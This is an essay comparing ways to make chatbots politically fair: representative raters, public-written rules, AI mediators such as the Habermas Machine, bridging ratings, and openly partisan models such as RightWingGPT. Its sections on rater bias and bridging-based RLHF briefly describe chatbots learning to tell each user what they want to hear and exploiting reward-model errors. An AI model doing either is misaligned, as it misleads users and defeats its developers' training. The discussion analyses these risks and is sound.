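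Finally, the developer either trains a reward model on the ratings or uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on pairs of better and worse answers without a reward model. Either way, the developer has to decide how to combine conflicting ratings.

### Mirroring the population or balancing the sides

A sample that mirrors the population has raters for each view in proportion to its share of the public. The alternative is to give each side equal weight, however many people belong to it. Suppose 50% of a country favours school vouchers, 45% opposes them, and 5% wants the state to stop paying for schools. In a mirrored sample of 1,000, the smallest group has 50 raters, or 5% of the influence. Equal weighting would raise that to a third.

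Suppose also that a paragraph on the small group's view would raise that group's ratings by 70 points out of 100 and lower everyone else's. If the developer averages the ratings, the paragraph raises the average in the mirrored sample only if it lowers everyone else's ratings by less than about 3.7 points. With equal weights, it raises the average as long as their ratings fall by less than 35 points. A mirrored sample can therefore protect a view held by 5% of people, but only if the majority hardly minds it. Equal weights protect the view despite much stronger objections, and they would also protect a conspiracy theory with the same following.

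Equal weighting also requires someone to decide which groups count as sides. If the developer recognises only supporters and opponents of vouchers, the people who want no state-funded schools count as opponents, and their influence falls back to 5%. If a large group can get itself counted as two sides, its weight doubles.

González Barman and colleagues discuss giving extra weight to marginalised groups as a form of affirmative action, but do not settle how much. They also ask whether to exclude some outlooks, such as that of a Christian fundamentalist whose ratings reflect sexist assumptions, and suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a moral boundary. Such exclusions fit poorly with the aim of including all political views. A developer who drops a rater because of his views on gender also loses his views on school vouchers, and if such raters are mostly conservative, the sample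 moves left. The developer could avoid some of this problem by following another of their suggestions and asking some raters to judge openly as liberals and others as conservatives, so that they pull the model in different directions.

### How the choice of raters changes who is satisfied

The best-known attempt to gather feedback from a broad public is PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues collected in late 2023. It contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people born in 75 countries and 21 language models, since replaced by newer ones. Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant rated the answers on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued the conversation with the highest-rated model.

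In one case study, the researchers used these ratings to simulate a few people choosing a model for everybody. They repeatedly drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from their representative samples. They also drew groups of 100 that were all male, all white or all aged 45 and over. Each group chose the model it rated highest on average. The researchers then measured how much the whole sample and the people outside the group liked that model.

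Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. In the American sample, all-male groups made worse choices for the population than mixed groups of the same size. All-white groups appeared to make slightly better choices for the population as a whole than representative groups, but those choices left non-white participants worse off. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white group and missed this harm. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when shown with three others.

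The groups in this simulation chose between finished models, and nobody trained a model on their ratings. The simulation also did not compare liberals with conservatives. Just as the all-male groups chose models that served the population less well, a group of liberals would probably choose a model that serves conservatives less well, but PRISM does not establish this.

Participants in the same study also gave lower scores to refusals and, to a lesser degree, to phrases like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." These and other features of style explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Still, if people on all sides dislike refusals, representative feedback would push a chatbot towards discussing vouchers rather than refusing.

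### Training on liberal and conservative ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether raters' politics affect a model, using 1,095 raters from the United States and Germany. Each rater judged five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. All the prompts were about gender. A small model without safety training wrote the answers and was sometimes told to reply as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

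Conservatives rated the answers more generously than liberals in some respects. With other traits held constant, their odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were about 27% higher. The two groups' toxicity ratings did not differ significantly.

The researchers then used DPO to train separate versions of seven models on equal numbers of liberal and conservative ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers. The versions trained on liberal ratings scored 4.9 percentage points higher on emotional awareness, with no significant difference in toxicity. Since the two versions of each model differed only in whose ratings they were trained on, this is good evidence that raters' politics can change a model's manner.

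The reason the liberal versions scored higher is less clear. Liberals had been stricter, so their ratings may have given the models more to correct. But GPT-4o-mini's scores may also reflect liberals' idea of what emotional awareness sounds like. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with its scores 85% of the time, which suggests the scores are generally accurate but doesn't rule out a shared political preference.

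How the researchers handled disagreement made a larger difference. Raters gave differing scores in about 85% of cases in which several of them judged the same answer. The team trained versions on five treatments of the toxicity ratings and compared each with the untrained model:

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
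| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Keep only the first rater's judgement | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous judgements | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than taking the majority vote. The gap between these two treatments is 0.084, compared with 0.049 between the liberal and conservative versions, although the two figures measure different qualities. Averaging the ratings did nearly as well as keeping them all, so the benefit seems to come from counting minority ratings in some form. Using only unanimous judgements did worst, perhaps partly because it left the models few examples to learn from. A developer that recruits more conservatives and then takes a majority vote could lose much of the benefit of recruiting them.

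None of this shows that representative feedback reduces political slant. The researchers did not test what the models said about vouchers, taxes or any party, and a chatbot can become kinder about gender without becoming more politically balanced. They aimed for an even political spread of raters, but 54% leaned liberal and only 19% conservative. Raters' politics also did not reliably predict their individual judgements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement about toxicity was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives.

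### Letting the public write the rules

A representative group of the public can also decide on a chatbot's rules instead of rating its answers. This approach builds on Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution, and the developer trains the chatbot on those judgements. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic used a constitution based on public input. According to *C3AI* (2025), the researchers used a voting system to collect guidelines from the public and select among them. They then grouped and rewrote the guidelines by hand as principles, fine-tuned a model on these and evaluated it.

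*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the model trained on the public constitution performed as well as the standard one or better. That does not make it neutral, and the article objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. If 60% of participants wanted the chatbot to defend public schools, that principle could govern the answers given to the other 40%.

Rules are easier for the public to inspect than ratings. A parent can read "Give both sides of an education debate equal space" and object to it, but could not do much with 27,375 individual scores. However, the model may not apply a rule as the public intended. Coyne notes that a model learns what a principle means from its pretraining text, so a public split evenly over vouchers might agree on "be fair to both sides" and leave a left-leaning model to decide what is fair. *C3AI* also pointed out that nobody had yet investigated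 how closely a model trained on a constitution follows any specific principle in it.

OpenAI has sought public input on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presented a major update in February, when OpenAI was already running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gave a fuller account in August. About 1,000 people, a third of them in the United States and the rest in 18 other countries, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably want different answers. They ranked four replies to each prompt and explained their rankings. Three replies represented different opinions about how best to answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth.

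The company then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Agreement could therefore be poor on the questions that matter for political neutrality, despite the 80% average. OpenAI describes the range of its participants by age, gender, race, education and AI use, but not by politics.

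OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes to the Model Spec and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to those of the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. Internal reviewers then adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected some. They considered risks that participants judging single answers could not see, such as the use of a more permissive chatbot for large-scale political persuasion. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

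In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence, and OpenAI kept the authority. The exercise changed the document, but OpenAI did not report tests of a model retrained on the new rules, so it is unclear how much the chatbot's political answers changed. OpenAI later wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was still investing in collective alignment. The August account also mentions that there could be several default settings for people with different values, which would be a step from representative feedback towards an ecosystem of chatbots.

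### What can go wrong in practice

Raters usually come from online panels, which underrepresent some groups. PRISM's participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English. Ali and colleagues had too few conservatives and older people. Quotas can correct a group's numbers, but the people recruited may not be typical of the group. For example, a developer could fill its quota of Catholics with people who rarely go to Mass, and devout parents might still dislike the chatbot's answer about religious schools. Asking how often people attend services would help, but only if enough devout people join such panels. If few join, giving their answers more weight would make the result depend on a handful of individuals.

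Raters may also reward answers that agree with them. González Barman and colleagues list this as a known problem with RLHF and, citing earlier research, say it gets worse in larger models. In a balanced sample, preferences for and against vouchers might cancel out if everyone judges the same answers to the same prompts. The risk is greater when people write their own prompts, because these often reveal their politics. A parent who asks how to "rescue" her son from a failing public school probably favours vouchers. If supporters and opponents of vouchers both reward agreement, the model can learn to guess each user's side and agree with it. With a perfectly representative sample, it would learn to do this for users of all political views. Asking raters whether an answer treats their view fairly, instead of which answer they prefer, might reduce the problem, but neither PRISM nor Ali and colleagues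 tested this.

Cost is a fairly weak objection to collecting representative feedback. Ali and colleagues paid their participants about $6,000, roughly 22 cents per rating. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, which comes to about £16,000 for 1,500 people. These are small sums for a company that trains large models. A serious programme of political feedback would cost more, because judging a long answer about vouchers takes time, people outside online panels are expensive to reach, and the developer would have to repeat the work for other countries and new disputes. Checking the quality of the ratings also adds to the cost. Ali and colleagues removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, answering too quickly or giving careless ratings. If people with less education fail such checks more often, the checks will remove some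 of the people whom the quotas brought in.

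## The case for one assistant that looks for agreement

A chatbot trained on raters of all political views can still learn to tell each side what it likes to hear. Advocates of a consensus assistant want a single source that both supporters and opponents of vouchers use and trust to state their views accurately. Without one, they argue, each side learns about the other from its own media and the two cannot decide anything together. Parties, unions and churches can hardly fill this role because people usually see them as taking sides, but a chatbot that restates every position in terms its holders accept might be able to.

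The case for a consensus-seeking assistant draws on a view of democracy in which talking matters as much as voting. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that citizens have to recognise themselves in descriptions of what the public wants before they can consent to being governed. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give the example of donated kidneys in the United States. The old allocation rules took account of time on the waiting list and expected extra years of life, and critics asked whether this was unfair to the elderly. Patients, doctors and advocates debated the question in public consultations and took 20 years to agree on a formula with ten factors, which doctors and patient groups widely praised. Supporters hope that an AI mediator could help people reach such agreements much faster.

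### Predicting what each person will accept

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built an early system of this kind, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom and put them into 746 small groups. Members wrote short opinions on questions such as "Should we re-nationalise the railways?". A language model called Chinchilla then wrote statements meant to win the whole group's agreement, and members rated each statement from 1 to 7 for quality and for how much they agreed with it.

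The researchers fine-tuned Chinchilla on the statements that people had rated as well written. They did not use the agreement ratings at this stage because they wanted the model to keep producing a variety of positions. Instead, they used those ratings to train a reward model, which took one person's opinion and a statement as input and predicted how much that particular person would agree with the statement.

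For each question, the finished system wrote 16 statements, predicted every member's agreement with each, and combined the predictions into a score for the group:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the predicted agreements of the n members, and α sets how much extra weight the least satisfied members get. With α at 0, W is the ordinary average. As α grows, W approaches the lowest score in the group. The formula is undefined when α is exactly 1, so the geometric mean replaces it there. Suppose a statement against vouchers would score 7, 7, 6, 6 and 2 with five people, while a compromise would score 5 with everyone. The statement against vouchers has the higher average, 5.6 to 5. With α at 2, the compromise wins because it still scores 5, while the statement against vouchers drops to about 4.5.

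In theory, α determines whether the majority gets its way, but in the experiments, changing it made no reliable difference to how much the average member or the most reluctant one agreed. The researchers suggest that the statements with the highest average agreement already took minority views into account.

Participants preferred the system's statements to those of an untuned Chinchilla more than 70% of the time. In 65% of cases, they also preferred their favourite machine statement to their favourite opinion from another group member, though nobody had written those opinions to please a group. Members began on different sides in about half of the rounds. Everyone at least mildly agreed with a machine statement in only 40.8% of these divided rounds.

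A system could do well on such measures by writing pleasant generalities. To check for this, the researchers left out some members' opinions without telling anyone. Those members agreed with the statements 0.47 points less than the others did on the 7-point scale, but rated their quality about the same. This is good evidence that the statements depended on what group members had written.

### How the Habermas Machine works

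The later version is known as the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on groups of up to five people. A session on one question took about 15 minutes and went as follows:

1. Each participant writes a paragraph that gives an opinion and the reasons for it.
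2. A language model reads all the paragraphs and drafts many possible group statements, for instance 32.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, using that person's paragraph.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner, as if the group had held an election.
5. The participants see a few of the best drafts and rank them themselves, and the same rule picks the group's choice.
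6. Each participant writes a critique of that statement.
7. The first model drafts revised statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. The system and the participants rank these as before, and the participants finally choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Rankings replaced the scores used in 2022 because adding up scores assumes that one person's strong dislike can be weighed against another's, and it rewards people who exaggerate. The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the drafts two at a time. A draft that beats every other draft wins, and the rule has a further procedure for cases where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The explainer *Habermas Machine*, published on the forum LessWrong, says the researchers chose the method partly because near-identical drafts do not split the vote, which matters when a model has written all of them.

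### Five people and a voucher

In an invented example, a group discusses whether the state should give parents vouchers for private schools, and the second model predicts how they would rank three drafts. Draft A rejects vouchers and puts the money into public schools. Draft B gives a voucher to parents whose public school keeps failing. Draft C reads: "Every child should have a good school within reach. When a public school keeps failing, the state should help its pupils quickly, and no other school should lose money as a result."

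| Participant | Opinion | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic mother | Tax money should follow the child, to a church school if the parents wish | B, C, A |
| Father in a city | His son's school is failing and he cannot afford another | B, C, A |
| Teacher | Vouchers take money from the schools that accept everybody | A, C, B |
| Retired engineer | The state should not pay for religious teaching | A, C, B |
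| Father in the country | There is one school within driving distance, and it needs its budget | C, A, B |

Draft C beats A by three votes to two, and beats B by the same margin, so it wins. If people had voted only for their favourite, C would have come last with one vote. The rule has found the draft that the fewest people mind, but that draft is also vague. The city father writes in his critique: "Quickly could mean another report. My son needs a different school by September." The revision takes this up:

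"Every child should have a good school within reach. When a public school has failed for two years, its pupils should be offered a place at another school by the following September, with free transport. The failing school should keep its budget while it improves."

The group now has a deadline, free transport and a protected budget. Only the budget reflects an opinion someone held at the start, the country father's concern for his school's money. But the group has not answered the question. The mother may take "another school" to include the Catholic one, while the teacher takes it to mean a public one. The text no longer includes the mother's principle that money should follow every child or the engineer's objection to paying for religious teaching. If the state goes on as before, there will be no vouchers, and the mother will have agreed to a text that gives her nothing she asked for.

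The real systems have produced similar results. Bakker and colleagues describe a discussion among three people about lower speed limits. One wanted lower limits to cut pollution and deaths. The group statement called the current limits appropriate and proposed educating drivers about fuel and pollution, which reflected some of her reasons but not her conclusion. In a session on compulsory voting described in *Habermas Machine*, the winning statement mainly opposed compulsion and suggested that the government encourage turnout in other ways, an idea that no participant had raised. Four of the five participants ended up opposing fines for non-voters, and one still dissented.

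### What the 2024 experiments found

The study had 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. According to *Habermas Machine*, the advantage was slight, and the human mediators were untrained people from the same pool as the participants. The machine took seconds to do what took a person minutes. The comparison does not show whether the machine can match a professional mediator.

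Groups were also less divided after a session than before. People who only read one another's opinions did not move closer together, which suggests that the mediation made the difference. But human mediators brought groups together about as well as the machine did, so having a common statement may matter more than whether a person or a computer writes it. A virtual citizens' assembly, with participants chosen to represent the British population, gave similar results.

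Two findings on minorities seem to conflict. To see whose views a statement reflected, the researchers turned the texts into numerical positions and measured where the statement fell between a plain yes and a plain no. The first-round statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, but those written after the critiques gave the minority more than its share. Yet Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, notes that participants' own opinions were more likely to shift towards the majority's position. Both findings can be true, since a dissenter who sees her objection in the final text may feel heard and then find it easier to go along with the others.

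Tessler and colleagues concede in their 2026 paper that the measurement also has a weakness. Common ground often comes from reframing the issue, and a new framing may not lie anywhere between yes and no, as with the free transport in the voucher example.

The choice of questions probably helped. A language model generated most of them, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke extremist or offensive replies. They had good reasons to do this, but they may have excluded the disputes in which people most need a mediator. Participants also write and vote in private and never speak to each other. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that this reduces them to suppliers and judges of opinions, and that the design overrates agreement. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues accept that people may build less trust and empathy this way than face to face,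 though they may also be franker in private.

An AI mediator cannot be the source both sides trust if people refuse to use it. Sharoff describes a survey in which 1,850 Germans considered possible uses of AI in public deliberation. They were less willing to take part if AI would be involved, and those already sceptical of AI were the most reluctant. They had not seen any output from the AI, and might have viewed it more favourably if they had. But if sceptics stay away, the AI will find common ground only among the people who take part.

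### From a mediator to a personal assistant

The Habermas Machine serves a group that has agreed to take part, but most people use chatbots alone. A parent asking about school vouchers on her phone is in quite a different situation.

The people who disagree with her are absent, so the system has to simulate them. The Habermas Machine also predicted people's reactions, but it had their written opinions. Even with those, the task is hard for a general chatbot. When the researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a person's written opinion and had it rank the statements as that person would, it did better than chance but significantly worse than their own much smaller model, which they had trained on real rankings. Newer chatbots may well do better, but a personal assistant doesn't have the written opinions and has to work from a general idea of what a teacher or a Catholic thinks about vouchers.

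In a private chat, the user is also the only critic, so nobody on the other side can object. The critiques raised approval of the statements in 2024, even after the researchers accounted for the extra time and effort people had put in, and they were the reason minorities got more weight. If a user complains three times that an answer is too kind to the teachers' unions and the assistant revises it each time, she will end up with her own opinion presented as something that both sides accept.

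A user may also not want a mediator. A parent who needs help with a voucher application or a speech for the school board has not asked for a compromise with people who oppose vouchers, and an assistant that adds one anyway is doing the job badly. Looking for agreement suits a plain question, such as whether the state should offer vouchers, from a user who has not taken a side. Even then, an account of the dispute that both sides call fair would probably serve the user better than a group statement beginning "We believe". Stray and colleagues tested such accounts with people who disagree.

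An assistant can help a single user in a political disagreement without either side compromising. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested messages, which the person could send, change or ignore. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents speak. Neither changed position on the policy. But the opponent was a real person who could answer back, so we can't infer from this experiment how an assistant should describe opponents who aren't there.

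A developer could bring real opponents back by consulting them in advance. It could run sessions with them on the few hundred political questions users ask most and build default answers from the results. This could work for vouchers, which people have argued about for decades, but not for a bill a legislator proposed this morning.

Groups of five are also a weak basis for an answer that millions will read. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues propose building up from small groups. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The machine would then look for agreement within each cluster of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Anyone could check the statements at each level. But suppose that 50 of the thousand want the state to stop paying for schools altogether. With random seating, about 60 tables would have none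 of them, and most of the others would have just one. Their view could disappear at the first level, before the larger groups considered it. The researchers also warn that seeking approval from a large population could produce short, bland statements.

### Sending an AI representative

Another solution is to give every absent person an AI agent that takes part on their behalf. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that does this. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It regularly checks the open discussions and joins those for which it judges its notes sufficient. It writes an opinion for its user, ranks the statements that other agents have proposed, and may propose one itself. The platform uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement. When a new statement arrives, the platform puts it in the middle of each agent's existing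 ranking until that agent ranks it. Users can correct anything at any time, and a weekly email points out an action that may have misrepresented them.

By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions from 140 discussions, and the agents tended to sound alike. On a scale where identical texts score 1, opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same discussion, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same words. Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, and the users interviewed may already have had unusual views. Even so, the most likely explanation is that agents fill gaps in their notes with the underlying model's default tendencies. If the model tends to produce arguments against vouchers,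 hundreds of "representatives" could oppose vouchers while many of their users favour them.

Users were supposed to catch such errors, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents had ever revised one. Some of the others were presumably content, but most of them probably hadn't checked.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a final statement. They wanted statements that users would recognise as their own and that a policymaker could act on. Two other AI models judged the statements, using each agent's profile. To assess whether users would recognise a statement as their own, the models compared it with a basic one written by a single model from all the opinions. They rated how well a policymaker could act on it from 1 to 5.

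| Method | Preferred to the basic statement: GPT-5.4 mini / Claude Haiku 4.5 | Practical detail: GPT-5.4 mini / Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank statements | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

The researchers conclude that a statement has to give up some detail to be representative. The voucher example makes this plausible, since a September deadline might offend people who have no objection to "help its pupils quickly". But the size of the trade-off depends heavily on the judge. When Claude judged, the specific statements were almost as representative as the agents' own and scored nearly twice as high for detail. The comparison covered ten discussions, and no user judged the results. Revel and Pénigaud would be wary of acting on either kind of statement without further debate. They think such tools can help a public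 understand itself, but warn against treating the tools' output as a binding decision.

### Approval across the divide

Of the systems in everyday use, Community Notes on the social network X is the most similar to a consensus assistant. Users write short notes that correct or add context to a post, and other users rate them. Revel and Pénigaud explain that the algorithm arranges the ratings in a table of users and notes, infers from the pattern which users tend to disagree, and selects notes that appeal to people who otherwise have little in common, rather than simply those with the most approval. They call this the bridging hypothesis.

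Suppose a post claims that voucher pupils always do worse in exams. Two groups of 1,000 users, which usually disagree with each other, rate two notes on the post. In one group 900 people like the first note, and in the other 100 do. The second note is liked by 450 people in each group. The first note wins a simple count by 1,000 to 900, but the second wins under a bridging rule. The algorithm infers the groups from how people rated earlier notes, so nobody has to register as liberal or conservative. But the divide it finds across all topics may not be the one that matters for school vouchers, where a religious Democrat and a secular Republican might both disagree with their party.

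The attraction for a consensus assistant is that real opponents supply the approval without having to meet or write an essay. Tessler and colleagues (2026) suggest that an AI could help participants in a deliberation write notes on each other's factual claims, or combine several dissenting notes into one. A rule like the Habermas Machine's could then determine which notes everybody sees.

A developer could go further and use the ratings for RLHF, giving a high reward only to text that both groups were likely to approve. But this would reward the chatbot for exploiting the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model had learnt that both groups like a modest tone and a link to an official source, the chatbot could earn a high reward by adding these to weak content. An error like this in training can affect every answer the chatbot gives, whereas the same error in choosing among human notes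 puts one poor note under one post. In 2022, Bakker and colleagues instead trained the writing model on quality and used predicted agreement only to choose among its statements.

The ratings are also limited to notes, which mostly deal with whether a claim, such as the one about exam results, is accurate or misleading. X can leave a post without a note when none wins approval from both groups. A chatbot trained on these ratings might learn to correct the exam claim in a way both sides accept, but it would learn much less about how to describe the disagreement between a parent who wants public money for a Catholic school and a taxpayer who does not want to provide it.

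## The case for many chatbots with different values

Supporters of an ecosystem of chatbots think that making one chatbot acceptable to more people is the wrong goal, even if better raters or a good mediator might achieve it. They argue that every answer about school vouchers rests on some view of what matters most, so people should be able to choose between chatbots that state their outlook openly. Newspapers, churches and schools already provide balance in this way. People don't expect a Catholic school to be neutral about God or a socialist newspaper to be neutral about taxes, because parents and readers know what they are choosing and can go elsewhere. Supporters of vouchers similarly argue that parents disagree about what a good school should teach, so the state should pay for a choice of schools instead of designing one for everybody.

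### Chatbots as a diverse press

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared chatbots with newspapers in a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Google's Gemini had recently produced images of a black George Washington, and critics called it "woke". LeCun replied that nobody could build an unbiased system, because "bias is in the eye of the beholder". Some facts are indisputable, but on matters of opinion, a correction that satisfies one group will look like bias to another. In his view, a big company can't risk offending many customers, so it makes its product cautious in ways that can't suit everyone. He didn't blame the engineers' politics.

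LeCun expects AI assistants to handle nearly all of people's contact with information, and thinks it would endanger democracy if those assistants came from a few companies on the American West Coast. He wants people to have many independent assistants to choose from, just as democracies have many independent news sources. But only a few companies can afford to train a base model, the large general model that others adapt, so he wants base models to be open. Governments, charities and groups of citizens could then download them and fine-tune them on their own texts.

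The argument suited LeCun's employer, Meta, which was giving away its models at the time, but he has kept making it since he left. In a speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he repeated the comparison with the press and presented Project Tapestry. Partners in different countries would train a shared model by exchanging only its weights, while each kept its own texts. Each could then adapt the finished model for its own population. This would more readily produce chatbots for different countries and languages than for the two sides of an American argument about vouchers.

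The comparison with newspapers is imperfect. At a newsstand, a reader sees rival headlines even if she buys only one paper, but someone who uses one chatbot sees only its answers. Newspapers also have their own reporters, whereas chatbots that different groups have fine-tuned from one base model are more like local papers that print the same news agency's reports under different names.

The podcast's host, Lex Fridman, asked whether separate models for left and right might divide people more. LeCun answered that there should be limits, as there are to free speech, and suggested a minimum set of safeguards for all models that each community could add to. Such safeguards might keep a partisan chatbot from being dangerous, but they wouldn't make people less divided.

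The technology analyst Ben Thompson made a related argument in his 2024 Stratechery article *Aggregator’s AI Risk*. A search engine offers many results, so a user who dislikes one can click on another, and the company can avoid blame for any of them. A chatbot gives a single answer, which can't please everyone. Thompson calls AI "the anti-printing press" for this reason.

Thompson suggests that Google could publish a collection of system prompts and use the one that best fits each user's interests, location and preferences, rather than have everybody move to separate chatbots. Companies like Google have such high costs that they need almost everyone as a customer, and different prompts would let them keep customers who disagree with each other. Thompson agrees with LeCun about the problem but recommends personalisation by one company, which would leave that company in control of all the answers.

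### The market of ideas and religious freedom

One argument for chatbots with different values is that people find the truth by hearing rival views compete. Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, an essay on a politics and technology newsletter, traces this idea through Holmes and John Stuart Mill, who warned that people who know only their own side of a case know little even about that side. On this view, a conservative chatbot is useful because it can argue for vouchers as well as a convinced supporter would, and people can compare its case with a liberal chatbot's.

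The case depends on people comparing answers from different chatbots. A parent who only asks the conservative chatbot gets none of the benefit Mill saw in hearing opposing views, and we would need experiments to find out how many users would do the same. The case also depends on competition rewarding good arguments, but a chatbot might attract more customers through flattery.

Another argument is based on religious freedom. A religious community believes it already has the truth in its scripture or teaching, so it doesn't need a market of ideas to discover it. It wants to live by its faith and pass it on without asking outsiders for permission. A devout family that asks a chatbot how to explain death to a child, or whether to choose a religious school, may want an answer from its own tradition instead of a survey of opinions. This argument would justify a Catholic or Muslim chatbot even if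 its users never consulted another chatbot and it persuaded nobody else.

Thompson's history of printing helps explain why believers might worry about relying on a general chatbot. Before the printing press, the Catholic Church was the source of religious authority throughout Europe, and cheap books and pamphlets helped Martin Luther challenge it. The United States later guaranteed it would have no official religion. If hundreds of millions of people put their moral questions to the same chatbot, its developer could gain some of the influence that a single church once had, without saying what it believes. Quartz reports that conservative guests at a lunch asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether Claude's ethics were Christian, Aristotelian or Nietzschean, and he said he wasn't sure.

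However, guarantees of religious freedom mainly restrict governments. A company that offers a secular chatbot does not stop a church from building its own. The argument is stronger if the state chooses the chatbot, for example by putting the same one in every public school. A religious community may also be free to build a chatbot but unable to afford one. Similarly, the right to attend a Catholic school is of little use to a family that cannot pay the fees, which is one reason religious parents ask for vouchers. Open models would lower the cost of a religious chatbot, but it might still be too high for a small community.

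Some religious advocates appeal to duty more than freedom. James Lasher, a writer for the Christian outlet Charisma News, welcomed a conservative chatbot called GIPPR and argued that Christians and conservatives who take no part in developing technology will be "left behind and rendered irrelevant". He cited Jesus's call to his followers to be "the light of the world". This reason for Christians to build chatbots doesn't give other people a reason to want them.

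### How to build a chatbot with an outlook

The quickest way to give a chatbot particular values is to write a system prompt for an existing model, such as "Answer as a Catholic who believes that parents are the first educators of their children." This takes minutes, but the model relies on whatever its training texts contained about Catholics.

Retrieval gives the model a chosen library, such as papal documents and statements by bishops. When a parent asks about vouchers, a search program finds the relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model bases its answer on them. The builder can change the library at any time, and the parent can check the passages. But the model still has to interpret them, and if the library contains nothing about vouchers, the answer reflects the model's own tendencies.

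With fine-tuning, the builder trains the model further on partisan or doctrinal text, which changes its weights. Earlier researchers often trained small political models from scratch. That costs too much for large models, so *PoliTune* fine-tunes existing ones towards chosen ideologies. A fine-tuned outlook doesn't depend on an instruction or a successful search, although it is harder to correct. A builder can delete a bad document from a library in seconds, but removing its influence from a trained model usually means training again.

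Builders can combine these methods. A Catholic chatbot could learn its manner from fine-tuning, take its doctrine from a library and follow a system prompt that tells it to send users to a priest when they need one.

### RightWingGPT

David Rozado built one of the first openly partisan chatbots and explained how in *Danger in the Machine* (2023). He started with Davinci, an OpenAI model closely related to ChatGPT, and hand-picked 354 right-leaning answers to political quiz questions and 224 longer answers on political subjects, drawing partly on conservative thinkers such as the economist Thomas Sowell and the philosopher Roger Scruton. He then used another OpenAI model to rephrase the questions, which brought the total to just over 5,000 training examples, according to his original post as quoted in the forum thread *The Crazy Years*.

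The computing for all the trials, training and tests cost less than $300, not counting Rozado's own work or what OpenAI had spent on Davinci. The resulting model, RightWingGPT, gave consistently right-leaning answers to quizzes that Rozado had not used in training, and the people he invited to a private demonstration agreed that it leaned right. A few hundred original answers were enough to change the politics of a leading model of the time. Rozado couldn't afford to keep the model running for the public.

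Rozado chose RightWingGPT's opinions to make it roughly a mirror image of ChatGPT, according to his description quoted in Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023). Those opinions included support for the traditional family, low taxes and a larger defence budget, opposition to legalising drugs, and a willingness to give up some civil liberties for protection from crime and terrorism. The opposite of one chatbot's opinions may not match what any group of people believes. A libertarian who agrees with RightWingGPT on taxes might want to legalise drugs, and a conservative Catholic might oppose its foreign policy. The tests do not show that conservatives would have accepted it as representing their views.

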